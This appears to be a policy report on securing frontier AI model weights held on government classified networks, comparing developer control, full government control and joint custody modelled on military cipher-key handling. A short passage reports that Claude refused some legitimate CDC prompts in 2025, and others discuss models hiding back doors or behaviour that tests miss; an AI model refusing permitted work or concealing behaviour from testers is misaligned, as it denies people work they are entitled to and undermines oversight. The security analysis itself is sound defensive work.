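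Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft for AI developers, especially those close to automating their own research. In other respects, an IL6 host is ahead of these companies. Private companies cannot run government background investigations, so the draft substitutes a five-level vetting system. It leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough and whether a company gains much assurance by certifying its own building. A host with a Secret region has cleared staff and a government-approved facility. As a government contractor, it can also obtain encryption equipment that the National Security Agency has certified to a higher standard than the draft's minimum. A developer trying to reach SL5 alone might therefore do well to start from such a host.

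### Cost and feasibility

A host asked to meet the draft today could fairly reply that it cannot buy the necessary chips. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, and that commercial designs are not meant to withstand physical attacks. Chip companies have to add the missing protections before they finalise a design, and that process takes years. The task force behind the draft wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, but it lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

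The draft gives no cost figures, but the host has good reason to expect high costs. DISA expects an IL6 cloud to be "an exact or close copy" of the company's commercial one, so the host can reuse designs, software and trained staff. A weight enclave with its own racks and software approvals would have no commercial version to copy, and only customers with classified work would share its cost. An agency that wanted a backup in another city would need a second enclave and a second copy of the weights, which someone would have to carry there.

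These arguments are much weaker against dual authorisation, which mostly requires software changes, a list of commands and enough trained people on each shift. A host could introduce it for copying or exporting weights without waiting for new chips. The same is true of removing interactive access from the servers that hold the weights. A host that wants to be the main custodian has little excuse for delaying either measure until 2028.

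It is harder to settle who should pay for enclaves and special chips. They would give the agency some extra protection for its own data, but the developer would gain the most. The host could reasonably ask the developer to contribute, and the developer could reasonably want some control in return.

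## The case for leaving control with the developer

A developer that helps pay for enclaves and special chips will want a say in how the host uses them. Taken to its conclusion, this view would have the developer set the security rules for its weights wherever a copy is stored, approve the people who may handle them and be accountable for any leak. The host and the agency would carry out the developer's instructions.

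The argument is that the developer has the most reason to pay for protections that IL6 does not require. After a leak, the agency can go on using the model and the host can go on renting out servers, but the developer has lost its lead. The developer's loss is still smaller than the total, which includes harm to outsiders, so a developer acting in its own interest would probably still spend too little.

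The developer also knows the model best, including how large the file is, which servers need it and how often a healthy system loads it, so it has a good chance of recognising an odd request for a copy. It can also set traps, such as the fake model weights that Anthropic (2026) lists among the security measures it planned in October 2024. Anthropic has begun to limit how fast data can leave the places where weights are stored on its own systems. A limit just under one megabit per second would mean that copying the one-terabyte model in the example took 100 days. A developer can calculate this limit, but on a Secret network the host has to enforce it, and only the agency knows how much traffic its work needs.

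Finally, the developer answers to the public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a California law, SB 53, that makes large developers publish their plans for managing severe risks. The law sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own plan, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Training a frontier model costs far more than such a fine, so publicity is probably the stronger pressure.

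Publicity does expose failures. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The lapse did not involve stolen weights, but it counts against relying on developers to run their own safeguards. However, Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself, whereas journalists revealed Microsoft's use of engineers in China to maintain Pentagon systems.

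### What developers promise about copies elsewhere

Stelling and colleagues scored the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The scores cover risk management as a whole, not just the security of weights, and they measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. Because Anthropic scored highest, using its policy to test what a government customer can rely on is fairly generous to developers.

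Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) dealt with hosted copies directly. It set a security standard called ASL-3, a grade on the company's own scale that is unrelated to RAND's SL3. Anthropic undertook to document how its models would meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment", which is a weaker duty than inspection. The report Anthropic issued in May 2025, when it adopted ASL-3, went further. It states that partners "must implement equivalent security controls" and lists nine of them, including audit logging, protection against insiders and approval of access.

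Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and states that attack indiscriminately, but not states that single out Anthropic. A frontier model on a Secret network is an obvious target for such a state, so the standard was a poor fit for the copies that governments hold.

The current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, is vaguer about hosts and has no clause on third-party environments. In it, Anthropic does promise to "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections". A customer could argue that the old duty therefore still applies, because the 2025 report counted partners' controls among the ASL-3 measures, but the policy isn't explicit about this. Its closest provision requires a designated officer to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.

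Version 3.4 also discusses models that could help a well-funded team make novel biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. For these it suggests security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, but only in a set of recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company reasons that it might fall behind if it kept commitments that its competitors did not match. That may be a sensible position for a company in a race, but it leaves an agency with no firm promise of protection against the state attackers it worries about most.

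The scaling policy may not be the document that matters in a dispute. Anthropic handles SB 53 in separate compliance papers, and its *Voluntary commitments* describes a Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, that also covers protecting weights. An agency negotiating with the company would benefit from asking which document it will honor for weights stored on someone else's servers.

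### Whether a host's employee is an insider

The wording of the 2025 policy led to a public argument about cloud hosts. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka pointed out that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams while storing its weights with Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which compete with it in AI. A senior executive at one of them could give such a team physical access to the machines. Habryka thought this unlikely, and estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three would judge an attempt worth the risk within a year.

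Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied, "We do extend ASL-3 protections to all of our deployment environments". He later pointed to a May 2025 amendment that excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the standard. A footnote defines these as insiders who have, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". Habryka took "insider" to mean Anthropic's staff and perhaps its contractors. Another defender of the policy thought it included people at partner companies with authorised access to the weights, and doubted that there were thousands of them. He was unsure why the footnote referred to access to systems rather than to weights, and said he would press for clearer wording.

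In the trillion-parameter example, the disagreement determines whether Anthropic's ASL-3 commitment covers theft by a technician who copies the file from a storage server. If the host's employees can be insiders, the technician is a sophisticated insider, and the commitment never covered that theft. On Habryka's reading, the technician is an outsider, and the commitment applies. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite removed the clause on third-party environments without settling the question, so a government customer would have to settle it by contract.

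### What OpenAI kept in its Pentagon agreement

OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon shows how much control a developer can keep on a classified network. OpenAI has published some of the contract's wording and its own account of the terms. The published account covers how the Pentagon may use the models but not who guards the weights, so the last column of the table is an inference.

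| What OpenAI says it kept | Terms | Likely value against theft |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only deployment | No models on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field | Fewer places hold a copy |
| Its own safety layer | OpenAI runs and updates classifiers, programs that screen use of the model; it supplies no "guardrails off" models | None once a thief runs the weights elsewhere |
| Cleared staff | Engineers help the government on the spot; safety researchers stay "in the loop" | Some early warning, if the host lets them see enough |
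| Limits on customers | The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, need a new agreement | Fewer networks hold a copy |
| A right to terminate | OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks it | None, unless someone then deletes the weights |

Cloud-only deployment is the most useful of these for protecting weights. An enemy can capture a model along with the vehicle or drone it runs on, whereas a data centre has guards. Bloomberg Government noted that cloud systems are also easier to control or cut off if something goes wrong, but that they can run automated decision-making. This weakens OpenAI's claim that keeping its models off edge devices rules out their use in fully autonomous weapons.

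Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attacked the agreement in an internal memo that leaked to the press. Fortune (2026) reported in March that he called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and Sam Altman's public statements "straight up lies". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as safety theater*, he thought safety-layer safeguards were largely ineffective and objected that the contract let the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes". TechRadar's *Straight up lies* reports that he also accused OpenAI of caring more about "placating employees" than about preventing misuse. Anthropic had just lost its government business, and several people who had sympathised with the company criticised the memo. Amodei later apologised for it.

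Amodei was right about the contract's wording. The text OpenAI published allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the models from directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI replies that the contract holds the Pentagon to current laws and policies, even if they change later. The published clauses only partly support this, because they cite one Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons by date but cite most of the other rules without specifying a version.

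Some of what Amodei's memo criticized changed after he wrote it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* reported that OpenAI and the Pentagon had apparently not yet signed a formal contract when Altman announced the deal. On 2 March OpenAI added the limit on intelligence agencies and an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially purchased data.

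The safety layer is harder to judge from outside. OpenAI says its setup lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects the limits. For that to be true, some record of what users ask has to reach OpenAI's cleared staff, and OpenAI does not explain how. If such a channel exists, the company could ask for a similar one to report each time somebody opens or copies the weights. That would be a modest request compared with running classifiers on the Pentagon's questions.

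### Michael's remarks on responsibility

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said at a conference on 4 June that, given the "weaponization potential of these models", AI companies had a responsibility "to be careful and thoughtful about what they're doing". He was worried about companies releasing what he called cyber weapons, such as Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find and exploit flaws in software. His remarks were narrower than the view that developers must protect their models wherever they are, which the headline of Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026) makes him seem to endorse.

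Michael was talking about what users can do with a model, and the remedy he discussed was giving the government 30 days to examine powerful models. He did not mention stolen weights or the copies on the Pentagon's own networks. His remarks fit the idea that a developer remains responsible for a model after handing it over. If the Pentagon applied that idea to its own copies, developers could fairly ask for the means to meet that responsibility, such as a right to inspect the servers and to be told about intrusions. If the department refused, it could hardly blame the developer for a leak.

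### Leverage over public operations

The Pentagon's main worry about developer control is dependence. A company that approves everyone who handles the weights and supplies every update could slow or stop a military system during an unrelated dispute. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, still before the courts, was about permitted uses, not security, but it made the department wary of any supplier with a veto. In June 2026 the department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and "will no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune, 2026).

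Supporters of developer control can answer that having several suppliers already solves much of this problem, since an agency that can switch models has less to fear from any one company. But switching takes time, and the Pentagon took months to move off Anthropic's models. Each extra supplier also adds another set of weights to guard.

A better answer is to separate the power to protect the weights from the power to shut the model down. A developer can protect its weights with rules on who may copy them, a right to inspect, and prompt notice of anything suspicious, none of which lets it switch off a running model. The objection is strong against a remote off-switch or a licence that expires unless the developer renews it, but weak against a rule that two people must approve every copy. OpenAI's agreement suggests the Pentagon will accept quite a lot of developer control, since it let the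 company run and update a safety layer on the department's own work.

### Networks the developer cannot see

A developer may also be unable to use the control it has. Under Anthropic's two-party system, an employee who needs the weights has to present a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. On an air-gapped network, the request could not reach an approver at the company's offices. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would, as a last resort, delete weights it could not protect well enough. It could do that on its own servers, but on a Secret network it would have to ask the host or the agency to delete them and rely on their confirmation.

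Employees with security clearances are one way around this, and OpenAI has already promised to supply them. They could approve copies, read logs and watch a deletion. But a developer would need enough of them to cover every site and shift, and they might not be allowed to tell their managers what they had seen. Encrypting the weights so that only approved machines can obtain the key also gives the developer some control, without requiring staff on site.

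Neither measure gives a private company the means to stop a determined foreign state. *AI Security Priorities*, whose authors come from RAND, the security firm Irregular and several other organisations, concludes that AI companies face threats from states "that exceed what any single company can address alone". It calls for the government to share classified intelligence about threats, pay for protections that make no commercial sense for one company, and help vet staff. The paper discloses that Irregular sells security services to AI developers and could profit from some of these proposals. The point about intelligence is still hard to dispute, because an agency may know that a foreign service is targeting a particular data centre, and the developer will find out only if the agency tells it.

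## The case for full government control

A government that knows which data centres foreign spies are targeting could argue that it should hold the weights itself. Under full government control, the developer would give an agency its own copy of the model and have no further role. The agency would run the model on its own machines with its own staff, and would have a permanent right to use and alter it.

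The main reason for wanting full government control is to avoid depending on the supplier. If a supplier can withdraw a model during a crisis, officers who planned around it may have no immediate replacement. If the supplier can quietly make the model worse, officers may act on bad answers without noticing. If it can read what they type, it may learn about operations before they happen. A right to sue is little help, because a court would rule long after the operation was over. The supplier's good intentions are not enough either, because it can change its mind or come under new owners or managers.

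Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, supports the Pentagon on these grounds. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected to the uncertainty that arises when "a mission-critical AI vendor reserves control over lawful military uses."

Taken strictly, the argument also applies to the cloud host. The company that operates the machines can more easily switch a model off or monitor its use than the developer can. Los Alamos comes closer to full control because the government owns the supercomputer, but a contractor runs the laboratory. An agency that wanted to depend on no outside company would need its own data centres and enough skilled staff to run them. The Pentagon hasn't gone that far. Throughout its dispute with Anthropic, it relied on commercial hosts and tried to remove only the developer's control.

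### The "any lawful use" policy

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

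On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the request a general policy, requiring every department contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use". OpenAI accepted similar wording the following month. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He told the company that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He threatened that if Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the formal designation followed on 3 March.

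Two incidents help explain the department's alarm. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to either restriction. No commander would want to wait for a company's answer. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the contractor as Palantir. The government identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the operation, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to it.

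The "any lawful use" policy removes a supplier's contractual veto. It doesn't give the department ownership of the weights, a right to alter them or any say in how the developer trains the next model. Full government control would therefore go well beyond what Hegseth demanded.

### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also feared hidden biases and back doors.

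Judge Rita Lin ruled on the memo in California on 27 August. According to the undisputed facts in her order, Anthropic has almost no access to the Pentagon's systems. Its only role in deployment is to provide the model, either to the department or to its main contractor. Once the model is installed, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. The software gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the scoring system cannot block anything. The limits on use are therefore purely contractual.

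A deployed model also stays fixed, so to change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new version that completely replaces the old one. The cloud provider and the department test the new version before the department approves it. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, and only responds to the department's feedback.

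Most of these facts come from sworn statements by two Anthropic executives, who had an obvious interest in the outcome. But the models were on the government's own systems, so it was well placed to contradict them, and it offered no evidence of a back door. It also changed its argument. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from new versions. By the summer the government argued that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern".

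The table separates the powers that the dispute ran together.

| Power over Claude on the Pentagon's systems | Did Anthropic have it? | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off or changing a deployed model | No | A separate copy, which the department's systems already had |
| Reading prompts or risk scores | No | Keeping both inside the system, as happened here |
| Forbidding a use | Only by contract | An "any lawful use" clause |
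| Shaping the next version | Yes | Government training; testing helps in part |
| Declining to supply the next version | Yes, unless the government compels it | Other suppliers, or a model of the government's own |

In the trillion-parameter example, the defence agency's copy would keep working after a dispute with the developer, and the same weights would produce answers of the same quality a year later. The agency might lose its licence, its technical support or its host, but the developer could not remove the model from the Secret network.

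Government users are more exposed when the developer helps run the service. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene during use, and in 2025 it refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no evidence of malice, but the refusals show that a developer's design choices can unintentionally hinder public work. The fear that a supplier will withdraw or degrade a model is therefore better founded for ordinary online services than for the classified networks that caused most of the alarm.

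### Two courts and two laws

Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and she set aside the designation. On the narrower question of control, she found nothing distinctive about Anthropic's technology. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. She wrote that many suppliers of defence software could hide something in an update, and that the department was free to choose a different supplier.

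On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold a second designation, which Hegseth had made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law covers what "any person" might do to "manipulate" a system, while the law in the California case covers an "adversary" that might sabotage or otherwise subvert one. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, so the two rulings are compatible.

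Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. They gave the words in the 2018 law their dictionary meanings, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association. Under those meanings, to manipulate a product is to arrange or control it skilfully, and to deny a function is to decline to allow it, so neither requires a bad motive. The majority upheld the designation even though it accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions".

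For dividing security duties, it matters whether the majority was worried about access after delivery or about the design of later versions. Anthropic told the court that it had no back door and no remote kill switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". That reply concerns the next version, which Anthropic could train to refuse work that the department considers lawful. It would make little sense if access after delivery were the main problem.

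The majority also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson thought this reasoning would catch far too many companies. In her dissent, which CCIA quotes, she wrote that the majority would treat a contractor as certain to manipulate a product if it was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department found unreasonable. She read the 2018 law as aimed at deliberate subversion by deceptive means, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

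The majority's point about new versions is serious. A department that refuses every new version keeps a working model, but it falls further behind each month. Tests can catch a model that refuses ordinary military tasks, but are much less likely to catch hidden behaviour that appears only in a situation the testers never thought of.

But the same is true of every supplier. OpenAI, Google and xAI also train the next versions of their models, and accepting "any lawful use" in a contract doesn't prove that a model has no hidden flaws. The department also decides when to install a new version, and can keep the old one while it looks for a replacement. In May, Anthropic's lawyer told the court that the department could simply stop buying a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority held that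 Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude. That break removed one developer but gave the government no more control over how the others train their models.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, supports the company's reading of the law, arguing that Congress's wording points to different threats from those the majority found in a dictionary. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably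 agree to rehear the case. The full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

### The argument for open weights

Some supporters of government control take a stricter position and argue that only open weights, which a company publishes for anyone to download, are enough. Nobody can recall weights once they are out, which is a serious drawback after a theft but guarantees that a government with a copy can keep using it. The government can move the model between hosts, study it and fine-tune it to remove refusals without asking the developer. Supporters call this independence *sovereignty*. It matters even more to a country that buys its AI abroad, because its supplier has to obey another government's laws.

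The facts in the California case weaken this argument somewhat. Although Claude was a closed model, Anthropic could not switch it off on the Pentagon's systems, just as it could not have switched off a model with published weights. Open weights would mainly have left the Pentagon free to alter the model and to keep it after the contract ended. Even that freedom can be incomplete, since a publisher may attach a licence that restricts some uses. The publisher could not technically enforce the licence on a classified network, but a government that respects contracts would still have to take its terms into account.

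Open weights do less to solve the problem the D.C. Circuit's majority identified. The publisher still designs the next version and may decide not to publish it. An agency can train its existing copy further, which partly addresses the worry about being stuck with an outdated model, but fine-tuning is much better at changing a model's behaviour than at making it as capable as a newly trained one. A publisher could also hide a flaw in a published model, although more people could look for it.

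Using only open models would also put an agency at a military disadvantage, because they lag behind the best closed models and enemies could download them to search for weaknesses. A private copy of a closed model, with a permanent licence and the right to alter it, would give the agency most of the same independence without these drawbacks, so the claim that only open weights will do is too strong. But a developer might refuse to sell such a copy or charge an enormous price for it. For routine work, a slightly older open model that nobody can withdraw may well be the better choice.

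Open weights would also remove much of the security problem. A host need not keep weights secret if anyone can download them, though it must still make sure that nobody has tampered with its copy. But if the agency fine-tunes the model on classified documents, the altered weights may reveal some of the classified information. The agency would then both own and operate a secret model, and would have to protect the weights without a developer's help.

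### Shutting the developer out of security

With a closed model, the measures that stop a developer from interfering also stop it from protecting its weights. Suppose again that a technician copies the one-terabyte file from a storage server. A developer in Anthropic's position would probably find out only if the host or the department chose to tell it. Access to the risk scores would not help much, because they rate users' prompts, and a person can copy the file without prompting the model. The developer would need a record of every time somebody reads or copies the weights.

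Neither ruling prevents the department from sharing such a record. The D.C. Circuit's majority was concerned with training and contract terms, and seeing a list of file copies would give a developer no more influence over either. The department could reasonably object that even a list may reveal where servers are and when activity rises before an operation. The developer's cleared employees could instead read it on site. Anthropic was qualified to provide such employees because the Pentagon had granted it a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

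Removing the model creates a similar problem. In early March the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to take Anthropic's products off all systems within 180 days. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a transition, which might have let Anthropic check that every copy was gone.

The government answered in court that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models". That is a reason to keep the company away from military systems, but it leaves open who will protect the company's weights there. Theft was not at issue in either case. If it had been, the government could have argued that it is better placed to guard the weights because it has intelligence about foreign attackers and controls the sites or can set the rules for them. From its point of view, a developer with access to security records is one more organisation that spies could target.

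The case for full government control is convincing for foreign attackers, but less so for mistakes by the government and its contractors. A developer with a right to ask who could access its weights might have learned about Microsoft's engineers in China before journalists did.

The government also has less incentive than the developer to protect the weights, because it loses less if they leak. A developer that expects to be unable to monitor its weights can charge more, supply an older model or refuse to sell. An agency that insists on full control may therefore get a less capable model than an agency that lets the developer check how the weights are protected.

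## The case for joint custody, modelled on military handling of cipher keys

Under joint custody, the developer, the host and the government customer would each control part of what is needed to copy or move the weights, so none of them could do it alone. The arrangement is modelled on how the US government handles cipher keys, the secret numbers that scramble and unscramble its messages. Anyone who steals a key can read the messages it protects, and the owner may not notice for years. The government's system for protecting and accounting for keys and cipher equipment is called communications security, or COMSEC.

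### How a COMSEC account works

The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body, sets the national policy in its *National Policy for Safeguarding and Control of COMSEC Materials* (2004), which largely repeats a policy from January 1981. It requires every department or agency that holds keys to put all of them into a formal control system, and the National Security Agency (NSA) sets minimum standards for the offices that keep the records. The policy is still in use, and the inspection checklist in STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2026) cites it.

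The detailed rules are harder to find. DoD's *Communications Security* (2021) cites a 2011 CNSS instruction on safeguarding keys and a 2015 NSA manual, but its link to the manual leads to the Pentagon's Secret network. The U.S. Navy's publicly available *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) describes much of the practice, although some details may have changed since.

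Each unit that holds keys has an account. According to the Naval Communications Security Material System's *COMSEC Management for Commanding Officers Handbook* (2015), the commanding officer is ultimately responsible for the account and appoints, in writing, an account manager and at least one alternate. Inspectors ask to see the appointment letter (STIG Viewer, *COMSEC Account Management*, 2025). Outside the unit, a central office of record tracks what each account holds, and a controlling authority decides who may receive, transfer or destroy a key and judges how serious an incident is.

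A Top Secret key reaches the unit by government courier or with cleared staff who keep custody of it throughout. Two people sign for it, and the account records it by serial number. U.S. Army guidance calls for an inventory at each change of shift, every day, or just before someone locks the container, depending on how the unit works. When a new key replaces an old one, Navy users have 12 hours to destroy the old one, or until they next open the container if nobody is on watch. The Army also calls for a witness and a written record, and allows up to 72 hours if destruction equipment is unavailable after working hours. The NSA audits the accounts it oversees directly, and Navy units assess themselves twice a year.

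Units have to report lapses even if nothing is missing. If one person in a Navy unit learns both combinations to a safe meant to require two people to open, the unit has to change both combinations, count the contents and report an incident. This duty dates back to at least 1995, when the U.S. Air Force's *Reporting COMSEC Incidents*, since replaced, required units to send such reports to the NSA and the controlling authority.

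Private companies can hold COMSEC accounts too. Under the *COMSEC* section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a contractor that needs accountable COMSEC material nominates US citizens as account manager and alternate. Both must have final security clearances, and a government office of record then opens the account. The government also tells the contractor when to destroy a key. A host with a Secret region probably has an account already, and a developer with cleared staff could qualify if its contract required one.

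### Two-person integrity, dual control and split knowledge

*Two-person integrity* means that nobody may be alone with a protected item. *Dual control*, also called dual authorisation, means that two people must carry out or approve an action. *Split knowledge* means that no one person knows the whole secret.

The differences matter if a technician tries to copy the one-terabyte file in the example. With two-person integrity, a colleague watches at the server rack, which does not help if the technician is working over the network from another building. With dual control, the copy command does not run until a second person approves it, wherever the technician is. With split knowledge, the technician may succeed in copying an encrypted file but has only part of the key.

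NIST's glossary entry for *dual authorization* requires the "presence and actions" of at least two authorised people, each able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. Its entry for *no-lone zone (NLZ)* requires only that two or more cleared people in a room stay in sight of each other. For weights, the second person must understand the procedure, because a guard without that knowledge could watch an engineer type a command and not realise that it exports the model.

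The Navy uses split knowledge to enforce two-person integrity on its safes. Each safe has an "A" and a "B" combination, and no manager may know both. Nobody may change both combinations, or test both after a change. These rules apply to Top Secret keys from arrival to destruction, with exceptions for units in the field and for loading keys into aircraft.

The Navy's two-person rule does not apply to keys classified Secret or below unless a local commander decides otherwise. The trillion-parameter model runs on a Secret network, so a contract that copied the Navy's rule would not require two people. The parties would have to base the requirement on the value of the weights instead of the classification of the network.

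Two people can also conspire. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold cipher keys to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985 and recruited another specialist, Jerry Whitworth, to steal more. To make collusion less likely, NIST suggests rotating the people who share a duty.

Thiergart and colleagues justify the SL5 draft's dual authorisation partly by the limits of private vetting. They suggest enforcing it with approval software or split cryptographic secrets. But both approvers could work for the same company, and a senior manager could pressure them both. Under joint custody, they would come from different organisations, so no single employer could order both to copy the weights.

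### Custody records for copies of weights

CNSS defines COMSEC material as items meant to protect government communications. Model weights fall outside that definition, so the three parties would have to create a similar system by contract. Most COMSEC handling practices are easy to adapt.

| Practice for cipher keys | Equivalent for weights |
|---|---|
| A serial number for each item | A number for each stored copy, including backups |
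| An account manager and alternate in each unit | A named custodian and deputy at the developer, the host and the agency |
| A signed receipt on delivery | A receipt with the copy's number and a checksum, a short fingerprint of the file |
| Two people present when a unit loads a Top Secret key | Custodians from two parties present when the host installs a new copy |
| A witnessed destruction record | A signed record of which copy the host deleted, from which drives, and who watched |
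| A central office of record | A register that all three parties can read and none can change alone |
| A report of any lapse | A report of any missing copy, failed count or unapproved transfer |

Deciding what counts as a copy is harder. A large model is usually spread over several accelerators, and software may make temporary copies whenever a server restarts. The Navy tracks some cipher equipment by serial number and some only by quantity. A register for weights could do the same, listing each copy on a drive individually and recording only how many servers have the model in memory.

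Copies of the same weights are also identical, so nobody could tell from a leaked file where it came from. Encrypting each stored copy with a different key would distinguish the files only until someone decrypted them.

Even an imperfect register would be useful when a contract ends, because the Pentagon could give Anthropic a signed destruction record for each copy of Claude it removes, without letting the company onto its networks.

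The Navy's transport rules would also suit deliveries of model weights like o3's, which travelled in locked briefcases. A Navy courier carrying cipher equipment with a key loaded must pack the activating device or code separately. The parties could go further and send the encrypted weights and the decryption key on separate trips.

One objection is that each of the three custodians could assume another was paying attention. CoSAI's principle of one accountable party per activity is meant to prevent this. The Navy meets it by making one commanding officer responsible for each account, however many people share the combinations. For weights, the register could name one organisation as accountable for each copy, while the other two approve transfers and act as witnesses.

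The controlling authority, the one command that decides what happens to a key, is much harder to adapt. In the military system, the other holders obey it because of rank or contract. The government orders contractors to destroy keys because the keys serve its own communications. By the same logic, a developer could order the destruction of its weights on a Secret network during an operation. A department that broke with Anthropic over a contractual restriction is very unlikely to agree to that. COMSEC is therefore a good precedent for record-keeping and two-person control, but a poor one for sharing authority among organisations whose interests conflict.

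### How many parties should have to agree

The parties could share authority through threshold control, which would split the key that decrypts the weights into *n* shares and require any *k* of them to recover it.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a standard method for splitting a key in 1979. For a 2-of-3 arrangement, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each party gets one point on the line. Suppose the key is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 3x. The developer gets the point (1, 10), the host gets (2, 13) and the agency gets (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so no party can work out the key alone. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key. A 3-of-3 arrangement can use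 a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

Suppose a thief has probability *p* of stealing each party's share in a given year, independently of the others. The probability of stealing at least *k* of *n* shares is the sum of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ for every *j* from *k* to *n*, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* shares from *n*. For 2-of-3 with *p* at 1%, this gives 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or 0.0298%. If each party is available 99% of the time, the same formula with *p* = 0.99 gives the chance that enough parties are available to unlock the weights.

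| Shares needed | Chance of theft if independent | Chance of theft with a 0.1% risk of one flaw exposing every share | Time when the parties can unlock the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 2.97% | 3.07% | 99.9999% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.0298% | 0.13% | 99.97% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 97.03% |

Requiring any two of the three key shares instead of one makes theft about 100 times less likely. Requiring all three makes it about a further 300 times less likely, but the parties would then be unable to unlock the weights for about 11 days a year, compared with two and a half hours if any two shares were enough. A model already in memory would keep running, so the delay would matter mainly after a restart or when the agency wanted a new copy.

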